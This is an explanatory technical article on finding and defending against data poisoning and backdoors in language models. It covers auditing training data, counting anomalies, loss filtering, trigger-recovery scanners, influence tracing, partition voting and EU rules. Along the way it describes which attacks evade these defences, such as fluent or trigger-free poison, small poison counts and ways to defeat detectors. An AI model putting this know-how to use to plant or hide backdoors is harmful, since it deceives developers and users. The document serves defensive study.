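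Auditors can find more poisoned examples than a random check would by reading the most suspicious ones first, but measured gains have been limited. In 2020, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* tested this on an older kind of language model, with 50 poisoned examples that did not contain the trigger phrase. Many were in clumsy English, so the researchers ranked the training data by perplexity, with the least fluent text first. Reading the top 622 examples, about 9% of the data, uncovered 18 of the 50, compared with the four or five expected in a random selection of that size. A second ranking, by closeness to test inputs containing the trigger, uncovered 42, but it required knowing the trigger and reading 1,555 examples.

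Poison in later attacks is often more fluent. In the 2023 AutoPoison experiments, the planted refusals had slightly lower perplexity than the clean responses, so an auditor who started with the least fluent text would tend to reach the refusals late.

### Tests of the trained model

Bursztein's golden dataset can reveal a broad change, such as a filter that has begun to accept spam. It reveals a backdoor only if enough of its examples contain the trigger to affect the score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and ten of the questions contain the trigger. If the backdoor makes the model fail all ten, its score falls by about 0.8 points. Benchmark scores in *PoisonForge* moved by about a point on average anyway, so a drop of 0.8 points would not look unusual.

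Comparing the old and new models on real traffic has a similar weakness. If one request in 100,000 mentions *The Copper Lighthouse*, a comparison on 10,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of including even one.

Trigger-free poisoning is easier to find by reviewing each type of request separately, because ordinary requests activate it. Poetry made up 1.1% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena, so 10,000 similar requests would include about 110 for poems. At *PoisonForge*'s average success rate of 38.8%, the attacker's item would appear in about 43 of those poems. That is about 0.4% of all answers, too few to change an overall score much, but a reviewer who looked only at the poems would have a good chance of noticing that 43 mention the same animal.

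### Why most flags are false

Suppose a developer has a filter far better than any alarm described so far. It catches 95% of the poisoned examples and flags only 1% of the clean ones. The dataset again contains 100 poisoned examples.

| Training examples | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
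| 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows. The proportion of correct flags falls because there are more clean examples to flag by mistake. This is the base-rate problem, and it affects any test for something rare. For half the flags to be correct in the middle row, the filter would have to flag fewer than one clean example in 1,000.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. Deleting all 1,094 flagged examples in the middle row would remove 1% of the clean data and leave five poisoned examples, too few for most known attacks. That is a good tradeoff unless the deleted clean examples are concentrated in a few unusual topics that the model needs to handle. Reviewing the flagged examples by hand would take about 36 hours, much less than a random audit of 3,000. But a flag would be poor grounds for accusing the person who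 wrote the example, since more than nine in ten accusations would be wrong.

#### A test of individual voters

Chatbot Arena provides a real example of the base-rate problem. Its users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For each vote, the site calculates a number p, the proportion of earlier votes on the same pair of models that were at least as high as the new one on the voting scale. (It adds one to both counts, so that p is never zero.) A small p means an unusual vote. The site then combines a user's first j votes into a total:

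M = −2 · Σ log pᵢ

The site flags a user as anomalous if M is higher than chance would plausibly produce. It checks each user at five random points in the first 100 votes, so nobody can plan around the checks. *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing answers about scientific literature, adopted the same approach.

The researchers tried the test on 25 users who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. *Chatbot Arena* describes this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure appears to be the proportion of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 of 14. The test caught only 52% of the anomalous users. Those it missed had behaved normally some of the time, as would a contractor who mixes poison with honest work.

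The 13-in-14 figure also depends on anomalous users making up half the group. The site had 90,051 users at the time. If 100 of them were malicious and the test performed as it did in the trial, it would flag 52 malicious users and about 3,600 honest ones, so 1.4% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from one user in 25, but even a 1% rate would flag about 900 honest users.

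Most users would also supply too little data to test. Users averaged 2.7 conversations each, and someone who casts three votes has about a 14% chance of reaching any of the five random checkpoints.

### Counts by phrase

Counting is much more useful when a developer first divides the data into small groups, such as examples that share a phrase. An extra 100 examples are hard to notice in a total of 100,000. If they all contain a rare phrase, its count might rise from 5 to 105. But if they contain a common name that already occurs 5,000 times, its count rises by only 2%, which is within ordinary variation.

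A developer who has no earlier version of the dataset can compare its word counts with counts from the web. *PoisonForge* gives approximate web counts for the items it planted: 147 million for "birds", 114 million for "1997", 7 million for "Guatemala" and 6 million for "Michael Jackson". In ordinary text, "birds" should therefore occur about 21 times as often as "Guatemala". Ten poisoned poems that each mention Guatemala five times would add 50 mentions to a set of about 1,000 examples. That increase would probably stand out, but 50 more mentions of birds might not. If common words are also easier to plant, as these four items suggest, the words most useful to an attacker are the hardest to find by counting.

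In any large dataset, many phrases surge for harmless reasons, for instance when one contributor writes at length about Guatemalan history. Counting how often each phrase appears with each response helps to separate these surges from poison. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. If a name occurs in ten reviews, the chance that all ten are positive is 1 in 1,024, so among 5,000 such names, about five would have only positive reviews by luck. If each name occurs in 20 reviews, the chance is about one in a million, and luck is no longer a likely explanation. The film might still be good, so someone would have to read the reviews.

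This kind of count would probably have exposed Wan and colleagues' dirty-label attack, in which about 2% of the training examples named the same character, all with favourable responses. It would be much weaker against a name that is already common. If 5,000 reviews mention a name and half are positive, adding 100 positive ones raises the positive share from 50% to 51%, a change of about 1.4 standard errors. The count would also miss poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger, like those in the 2020 experiment.

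### Counts by topic and contributor

Topics are harder to count than phrases because software must first group the texts by subject. The Chatbot Arena researchers grouped their users' prompts automatically and found 600 topics, the largest with about 1% of the prompts. Film recommendations and ratings made up 0.2%. In a dataset of 100,000 prompts with the same mix, 200 would be about films, and 100 poisoned ones would increase that number by half. In a dataset of a million, they would raise it from 2,000 to 2,100. That increase is 2.2 times the sampling error, and about seven of the 600 topics would exceed that threshold by chance.

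Small groups deserve as much attention as large ones. *PoisonForge* uses 50 training examples for each harmless task and only ten, all poisoned, for the attacked task. An alarm that looks for unusually large groups would miss the attacked task because it is the smallest group in the dataset. But an auditor who read ten examples from each of the 21 tasks would read 210 in all, including all ten poisoned ones, and would see the same item repeated across the poems. A random audit would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. The advantage of sampling by task depends on the attacked task being rare in the clean data. If the dataset also had 500 honest poems, ten examples from that task would probably contain no poison.

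Grouping conversations by contributor helps an auditor only after the first suspicious one is found. *Chatbot Arena* reports that Anthropic's public preference data contain 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,370 each. If one person had poisoned 100, an auditor would need to read about 71 of that person's conversations for a 95% chance of finding one. Reading 71 from each of the 143 people comes to roughly 10,000, the same as a random audit of the whole collection. Once the auditor finds a poisoned conversation, about one in 24 of the same person's conversations would be poisoned, compared with one in 3,387 in the full dataset.

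### Counting in the model's answers

A developer can ask the trained model for as many answers as a test requires, even if the training data contains too few poisoned examples to find easily. Ten poisoned poems in a training set of 1,010 may lead the model to write hundreds of such poems in a sample of 1,000. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) used this approach in *Localize-and-Detect* to look for trigger-free poisoning without access to the training data, comparing each fine-tuned model with its base model.

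The method has two stages. The first gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text from each of 141 tasks, measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the second stage samples answers from both models on those three tasks. It looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never occur in the base model's. After discounting words repeated from the prompt, the audit reports the model as poisoned if any such string appears in at least 60% of the answers.

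Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, trained with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples each. They report that detection closely followed attack strength, with few false alarms on clean models.

The 60% threshold is the same rate at which an attack is counted as successful, so the method can miss weaker attacks that still affect many users. An item that appeared at the average rate in *PoisonForge* would not reach the threshold. Attacks with varied content are also harder to detect. If a model has learned to mention any year, as some did in *PoisonForge*, no single year is likely to reach 60%, though the words around it might. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag more stock phrases that a model picks up from harmless training.

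The auditor also needs the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. The method would not find an ordinary backdoor unless the auditor's prompts happened to contain the trigger.

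## Filters, training changes and checks on contributors

A developer who can't find a small attack by counting can look at how the model responds to each example, or train the model in a way that gives a few examples less influence. Most such defences reduce accuracy somewhat, whether or not the data are poisoned.

### Removing the examples with the highest loss

A model trained on thousands of correctly labelled reviews gives the word "positive" a low probability after a harsh review, so a dirty-label example that pairs the two has a high loss. In 2023 Wan and colleagues used this to filter training data. They trained a T5 model with 3 billion weights for two epochs on about 5,000 examples, 100 of them dirty-label poison. They then removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, about 315, which included half the poison. The model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the texts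 that named the chosen character, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3 percentage points.

About 265 of the 315 removed examples were clean, as expected when poison is rare. The 50 poisoned examples that remained had lower losses, and low-loss poisoned examples have the least effect on the film-title classifier. This may be why removing half the poisoned examples cut misclassification by more than half.

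The filter works only if the developer measures the loss at the right time.

| Training before the measurement | Share of the data to remove to catch half the poison | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | about 1,120 |
| Two epochs | 6.3% | about 315 |
| Six epochs | 53.2% | about 2,660 |

Before instruction tuning, the model does poorly on honest examples too, so the poisoned ones do not stand out. After two epochs, it has learned the general pattern but not the poisoned exceptions. If it gives a false label a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, far above that of an ordinary review. By the sixth epoch, it has learned the exceptions too. Once it gives the false label a probability of 0.95, the loss is only 0.05, the same as for an honest label with that probability. By then the filter was slightly worse than chance, since removing 53.2% of the data at random would remove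 53.2% of the poison on average.

A developer doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so they can't tell when in training the filter works best. They could add some harmless mislabelled examples and measure the loss when those stand out most, but the model might learn an attacker's examples faster or more slowly.

The filter also works better against dirty-label poison than clean-label poison. It would tend to keep fluent poison, such as the refusals planted in the AutoPoison experiments. Removing half the poison is not always enough. If an attacker planted 100 examples, 50 would remain, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a Llama model comply with harmful requests. In a set of a million examples, removing the top 6.3% would discard 63,000, many of them probably hard or unusual examples that the model needs.

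### Stopping early or taking smaller steps

Because the model learns the poison later than the clean data, a developer can also stop training before it has learned much of the poison. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two epochs instead of ten, the misclassification rate was 21.4% instead of 92.8%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 4.5 points lower. Training for the full ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate was worse on both measures, with a misclassification rate of 29.9% and an accuracy loss of 8.0 points.

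Stopping training early is a weaker defence for newer models. Two epochs with 100 poisoned examples amount to 200 exposures, while the attack Souly and colleagues tested on a Llama model needed about 50, in a single epoch. When training lasts only one epoch, a developer can't stop early without discarding data. Wan and colleagues also found that larger models reached the same misclassification rate in fewer training steps, so a large model may learn the poison sooner after learning the task.

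An attacker can also make up for a lower learning rate by adding more examples. In the language test on GPT-3.5-turbo, 90 examples were enough even at the lower rate, fewer than one contractor would produce on a project like InstructGPT's.

### Computing the loss on every token

Developers usually compute the loss only on the response. *PoisonForge* compared this with computing the loss on both the instruction and the response, using three models on the poem task. The table shows the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the 16 poisoning configurations.

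| Model | Loss on the response only | Loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

For the Qwen model, the attack failed completely in seven of the 16 configurations. *PoisonForge* attributes the effect to dilution. The instructions contain none of the attacker's content, so a large part of the gradient now comes from predicting harmless text.

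The poisoned pairs made up about 3,000 of the 171,000 tokens in a representative training set, or 1.8%. If the 1,000 clean responses averaged 20 tokens each and the loss covered only responses, the poison would supply about 13% of the tokens that the model learns to predict. Including the instructions in the loss lowers this to 1.8%. If this dilution explains why the defence works, the defence should help much less when the clean responses are long.

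Developers can make this change with one setting and without knowing anything about the attack, but it brings back the drawbacks that masking the instruction avoids. The average attack success rate is still 17.7%, too high for developers to rely on this change alone.

Training all the weights instead of a small added set weakened the attack even more in *PoisonForge*, but it did not stop the attacks of Chaudhari and colleagues. Full training did not hurt performance on three standard benchmarks, where the fully trained models scored slightly higher than the originals in eight of nine comparisons.

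### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Corrective training works quickly when the developer knows what the planted behaviour is. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to get a similar benefit without that knowledge, using a two-stage method called MB-Defense.

In the first stage, the developer adds backdoors to the training data. Kim and Lee used four made-up triggers, each paired with a meaningless string of words, and put each in 1% of the examples. A model trained on these data learns both the attacker's backdoor and the developer's. In the second stage, the developer takes 128 examples, few enough to check by hand, and trains the model to give the proper response even when one of the known triggers is present. The loss is

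L = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

CE is the ordinary loss on a clean instruction x and response y, σ is the logistic function, and π is the probability the model gives to a response. The instruction x_d contains the developer's trigger, and y_d is the meaningless response. Lowering the loss makes the proper response more probable relative to the meaningless one. The weight λ was 0.1.

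Removing the developer's backdoors helps against the attacker's only if the model handles them in similar ways. To check, Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal state after the first stage. Directions shared by the attacker's and the developer's triggers accounted, on average, for about 25% of the shift when the attack produced rude replies and 37% when it produced refusals. Randomly chosen directions accounted for around 0.1% or less. The developer's triggers also sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour.

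The researchers tested four kinds of trigger and two behaviours on Llama 2 (2023) and Qwen 3 (2025). The ASR ranged from 35.8% to 96.3% before MB-Defense and was at most 3.7% after it. Further training on the 128 clean examples alone reduced the ASR far less. When an inserted sentence made Llama 2 rude, this training reduced the ASR from 96.3% to 91.3%, while MB-Defense reduced it to 0.5%.

Kim and Lee report that defending a model lowers its accuracy by less than 7% compared with the poisoned version. Most developers will want to know the loss compared with a clean model, which is often larger. The unpoisoned Qwen 3 model handled 90.4% of test instructions correctly, and the defended versions handled between 76.6% and 88.9%.

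The number of triggers the developer adds also matters. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on a smaller Qwen 3 model that the attack had made rude.

| Developer's triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewritten style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

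Kim and Lee suspect that with six triggers the model learns to react to anything odd in the input, including the attacker's trigger. A developer who doesn't know that trigger could not test for this, and so might choose six without noticing that the defence had failed.

All these attacks poisoned 20% of a set of 52,000 examples, or more than 10,000. A backdoor learned from 50 examples might be weaker and easier to remove, or it might share less with the developer's backdoors, and these tests can't show which. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) also adds known triggers and then trains the model to respond normally, and its results support the general idea. It reports an average ASR of 4.41%, with clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original model's.

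### Recovering a trigger from the trained model

A developer who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, and an ordinary security scan is little help. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can find harmful code in a model's files, but a backdoor is a behaviour stored in the model's weights.

Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner works because these models tend to memorise poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

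The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the resulting texts resemble training examples. The scanner searches them for recurring strings, places pieces of these strings before ordinary questions, and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The first sign is that few of the model's attention links run from the rest of the prompt to the piece. The second is that the output becomes more predictable, and the third is that it differs greatly from the model's normal answer. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

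The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed phrase and five of six that produce insecure code. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data or any guess about the planted behaviour.

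Its main weakness is that it depends on the model having memorised a fairly fixed trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until the models stopped improving, and a model that saw 50 poisoned examples only once might memorise much less. Triggers defined by meaning are also harder to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

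Other ways of finding triggers have similar gaps. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what behaviour had been planted in their models and looked for the triggers, which were defined by meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to identify part of a trigger from a model's weights, without running the model. The method found a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the tests used only two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The paper also reports two ways to defeat the method.

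In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found other strings that made the models misbehave.

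A simpler method ranked about 24,000 candidate tokens by how often each set off the feared behaviour on roughly 150 prompts. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and tested each candidate in the position used in training. The result therefore shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding it. Testing even this list takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion candidates for two-token triggers.

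Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. But they found that poisoning can make a model unusually easy to trick into harmful answers without using the backdoor's trigger, which may give an auditor reason to investigate before finding the trigger.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

After someone notices a suspicious answer, a developer who still has the training data can look for the examples that caused it. The most direct method would be to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but with 100,000 examples this takes 100,000 training runs. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating from a single trained model how its answer would change if one example counted slightly more.

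*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several tracing methods on models trained on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. Gradient-based methods did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. The paper's own method, RepT, also uses the model's internal representations and identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. But 5% of the data was poisoned, so this result is weak evidence of how well RepT would find ten poisoned examples in a million.

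Removing examples one at a time can also fail to identify the poisoned ones. Suppose an attack needs 50 poisoned examples and the attacker planted 100. Removing any one leaves 99, so the bad answer stays the same and each example seems to have no effect, although together they caused the behaviour. Estimates of an example's effect can be wrong for other reasons too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several recent studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

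The developer must also define the behaviour to trace. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a Qwen 3 model learned to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. Some harmless training examples also contained the trigger, so searching for examples that resembled it would have cast suspicion on innocent contributors. How well the tracing separated poisoned examples from harmless ones depended on how the researchers specified the behaviour.

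Tracing is therefore most useful after a user or tester has found the backdoor. The developer can then trace it to one or two poisoned examples and check everything else the same person submitted.

### A vote that a few examples can't change

Unlike the defences described so far, partitioning guarantees some protection, at least for models that choose from a fixed set of labels. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote on every input.

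The rule for assigning an example to a part must depend only on that example, so that adding a new one doesn't move the others. Each poisoned example then affects one part, one model and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, the winner loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. With k poisoned examples, the result can't change as long as

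lead > 2k

Suppose 101 models classify a review, and 71 vote "negative" and 30 "positive". Twenty poisoned examples could reduce the lead from 41 votes to 1 but couldn't reverse the result, while 21 might. The guarantee holds for any trigger and for both clean-label and dirty-label examples. It covers only the data that the developer divided among the models, so poison in a pretrained model that all 101 share could still change every vote.

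This guarantee holds up to a set number of poisoned examples, which is the quantity that matters in most instruction-tuning experiments. To withstand k poisoned examples, the developer needs at least 2k + 1 models, even if they all agree. That number stays the same as the dataset grows, so adding clean data becomes useful again because each model gets more of it.

| Poisoned examples to withstand | Models needed | Examples per model, 100,000 in total | Examples per model, 1,000,000 in total |
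|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | about 4,800 | about 48,000 |
| 100 | 201 | about 500 | about 5,000 |
| 750 | 1,501 | about 67 | about 670 |

Training takes little more computation than usual, because each model trains on only its own part of the data. Running the system takes much more, since all 201 models have to process every request. Each model also learns less than one trained on all the data, so the vote may be less accurate even when there is no attack. Real votes are rarely unanimous, so the developer would need more models than the table shows.

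Free text is even harder to protect by voting. If 201 models write advice about sleep, they will probably write 201 different answers, and none will win. The developer could have them vote on one token at a time, but the lead is small wherever several words would do. If 60 of 101 models choose "bedroom" and 41 choose "room", ten poisoned examples could reverse the choice. All the models would then continue from the changed text, so the guarantee for the rest of the answer would be lost. The guarantee for a whole response therefore covers only as many poisoned examples as its closest vote can withstand.

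Partitioning fits preference data better, because a reward model can vote for one of two responses. The guarantee would then cover each comparison, but not the language model later trained on the results.

Developers can also divide the data by contributor. If one person's examples all go to the same part, that person controls at most one vote, however many examples they write. With 40 contractors and 40 models, a lead of three votes is enough to withstand one dishonest contractor, and a lead of 11 is enough to withstand five. This is one of the few defences that work against a skilled insider whose examples all look correct.

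### Checks on people and records

Lower-effort checks on contributors can stop some kinds of attack. How well they work against an insider who submits clean-label examples depends on where the poison is.

| Check | What it can stop | Effect on a clean-label insider |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying identity | One person using many accounts | None, if the insider is a real contractor |
| A second person reads and approves | Obvious errors and wrong labels | Little, because the examples look correct |
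| A second person writes a new response | Poison in the response | Stops content planted in the response, but not poison that relies on the choice of instructions |
| Recording the source of every example | Untraceable changes to the data | None in advance, but makes removal possible |
| One model per contributor, with a vote | Any attack by a small minority | Stops it for labels if the lead is large enough |

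Identity checks stop one person from getting around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. But they don't show what a contractor intends or who later does the work, and neither does a vendor's skills assessment.

A second annotator has to work independently to be of much use. If he only reviews the first annotator's answer, he will probably approve a good response with a brand name planted in it. Writing a new response from the instruction alone would remove the poison, because he has no reason to mention the brand. But positive reviews of *The Copper Lighthouse* would stay poisoned, because he would label them "positive" again.

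The developer should also choose the second annotator at random. Suppose two of 40 contractors conspire and one of them submits 100 examples with false labels. His accomplice would be assigned about one in 39 of them, so only two or three would get past an otherwise reliable second check. But if a careful response takes half an hour, writing a second response to each of InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts would take 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person.

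A provenance log records who supplied each example, when they supplied it, and what the developer later did to it. It should also link machine-made rewrites to the original submission and keep its records when the developer merges datasets. For each example, the log can store a hash, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash would reveal edits made after submission, such as by someone with stolen access to a vendor's database, unless the attacker could also rewrite the log. It would not reveal poisoning by an insider, because the insider's examples are already poisoned when the log first records them.

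After someone discovers an insider's backdoor, the developer can use the log to remove that contributor's work, including every rewrite, and train again from an earlier version of the model. Without the log, the developer may have to discard a whole dataset or guess which examples to remove.

A developer can also test a contributor by training one model on all the data and another without that contributor's examples, then comparing the two models' answers. This is safer than training on the suspect's examples alone, because Clarke and colleagues found poison that works only when mixed with other people's clean data. The test takes one extra training run per contributor, which is feasible for 40 contractors but not for 5,000 employees. It will probably miss a backdoor unless the test prompts contain the trigger.

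### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, but a general chatbot is not high-risk simply because it is powerful. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data and to take account of its origin, which a provenance log would help them do.

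These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. Most freely licensed open models are exempt from this requirement. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and protect the models against cyberattacks. The term "data poisoning" does not appear in these articles.

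The Act does not specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand, and it does not require a particular test. A developer could therefore monitor the volume of incoming data, describe this as an appropriate measure, and still be vulnerable to an attack with 100 examples. Whether regulators would accept this may depend on the technical standards that accompany the Act.
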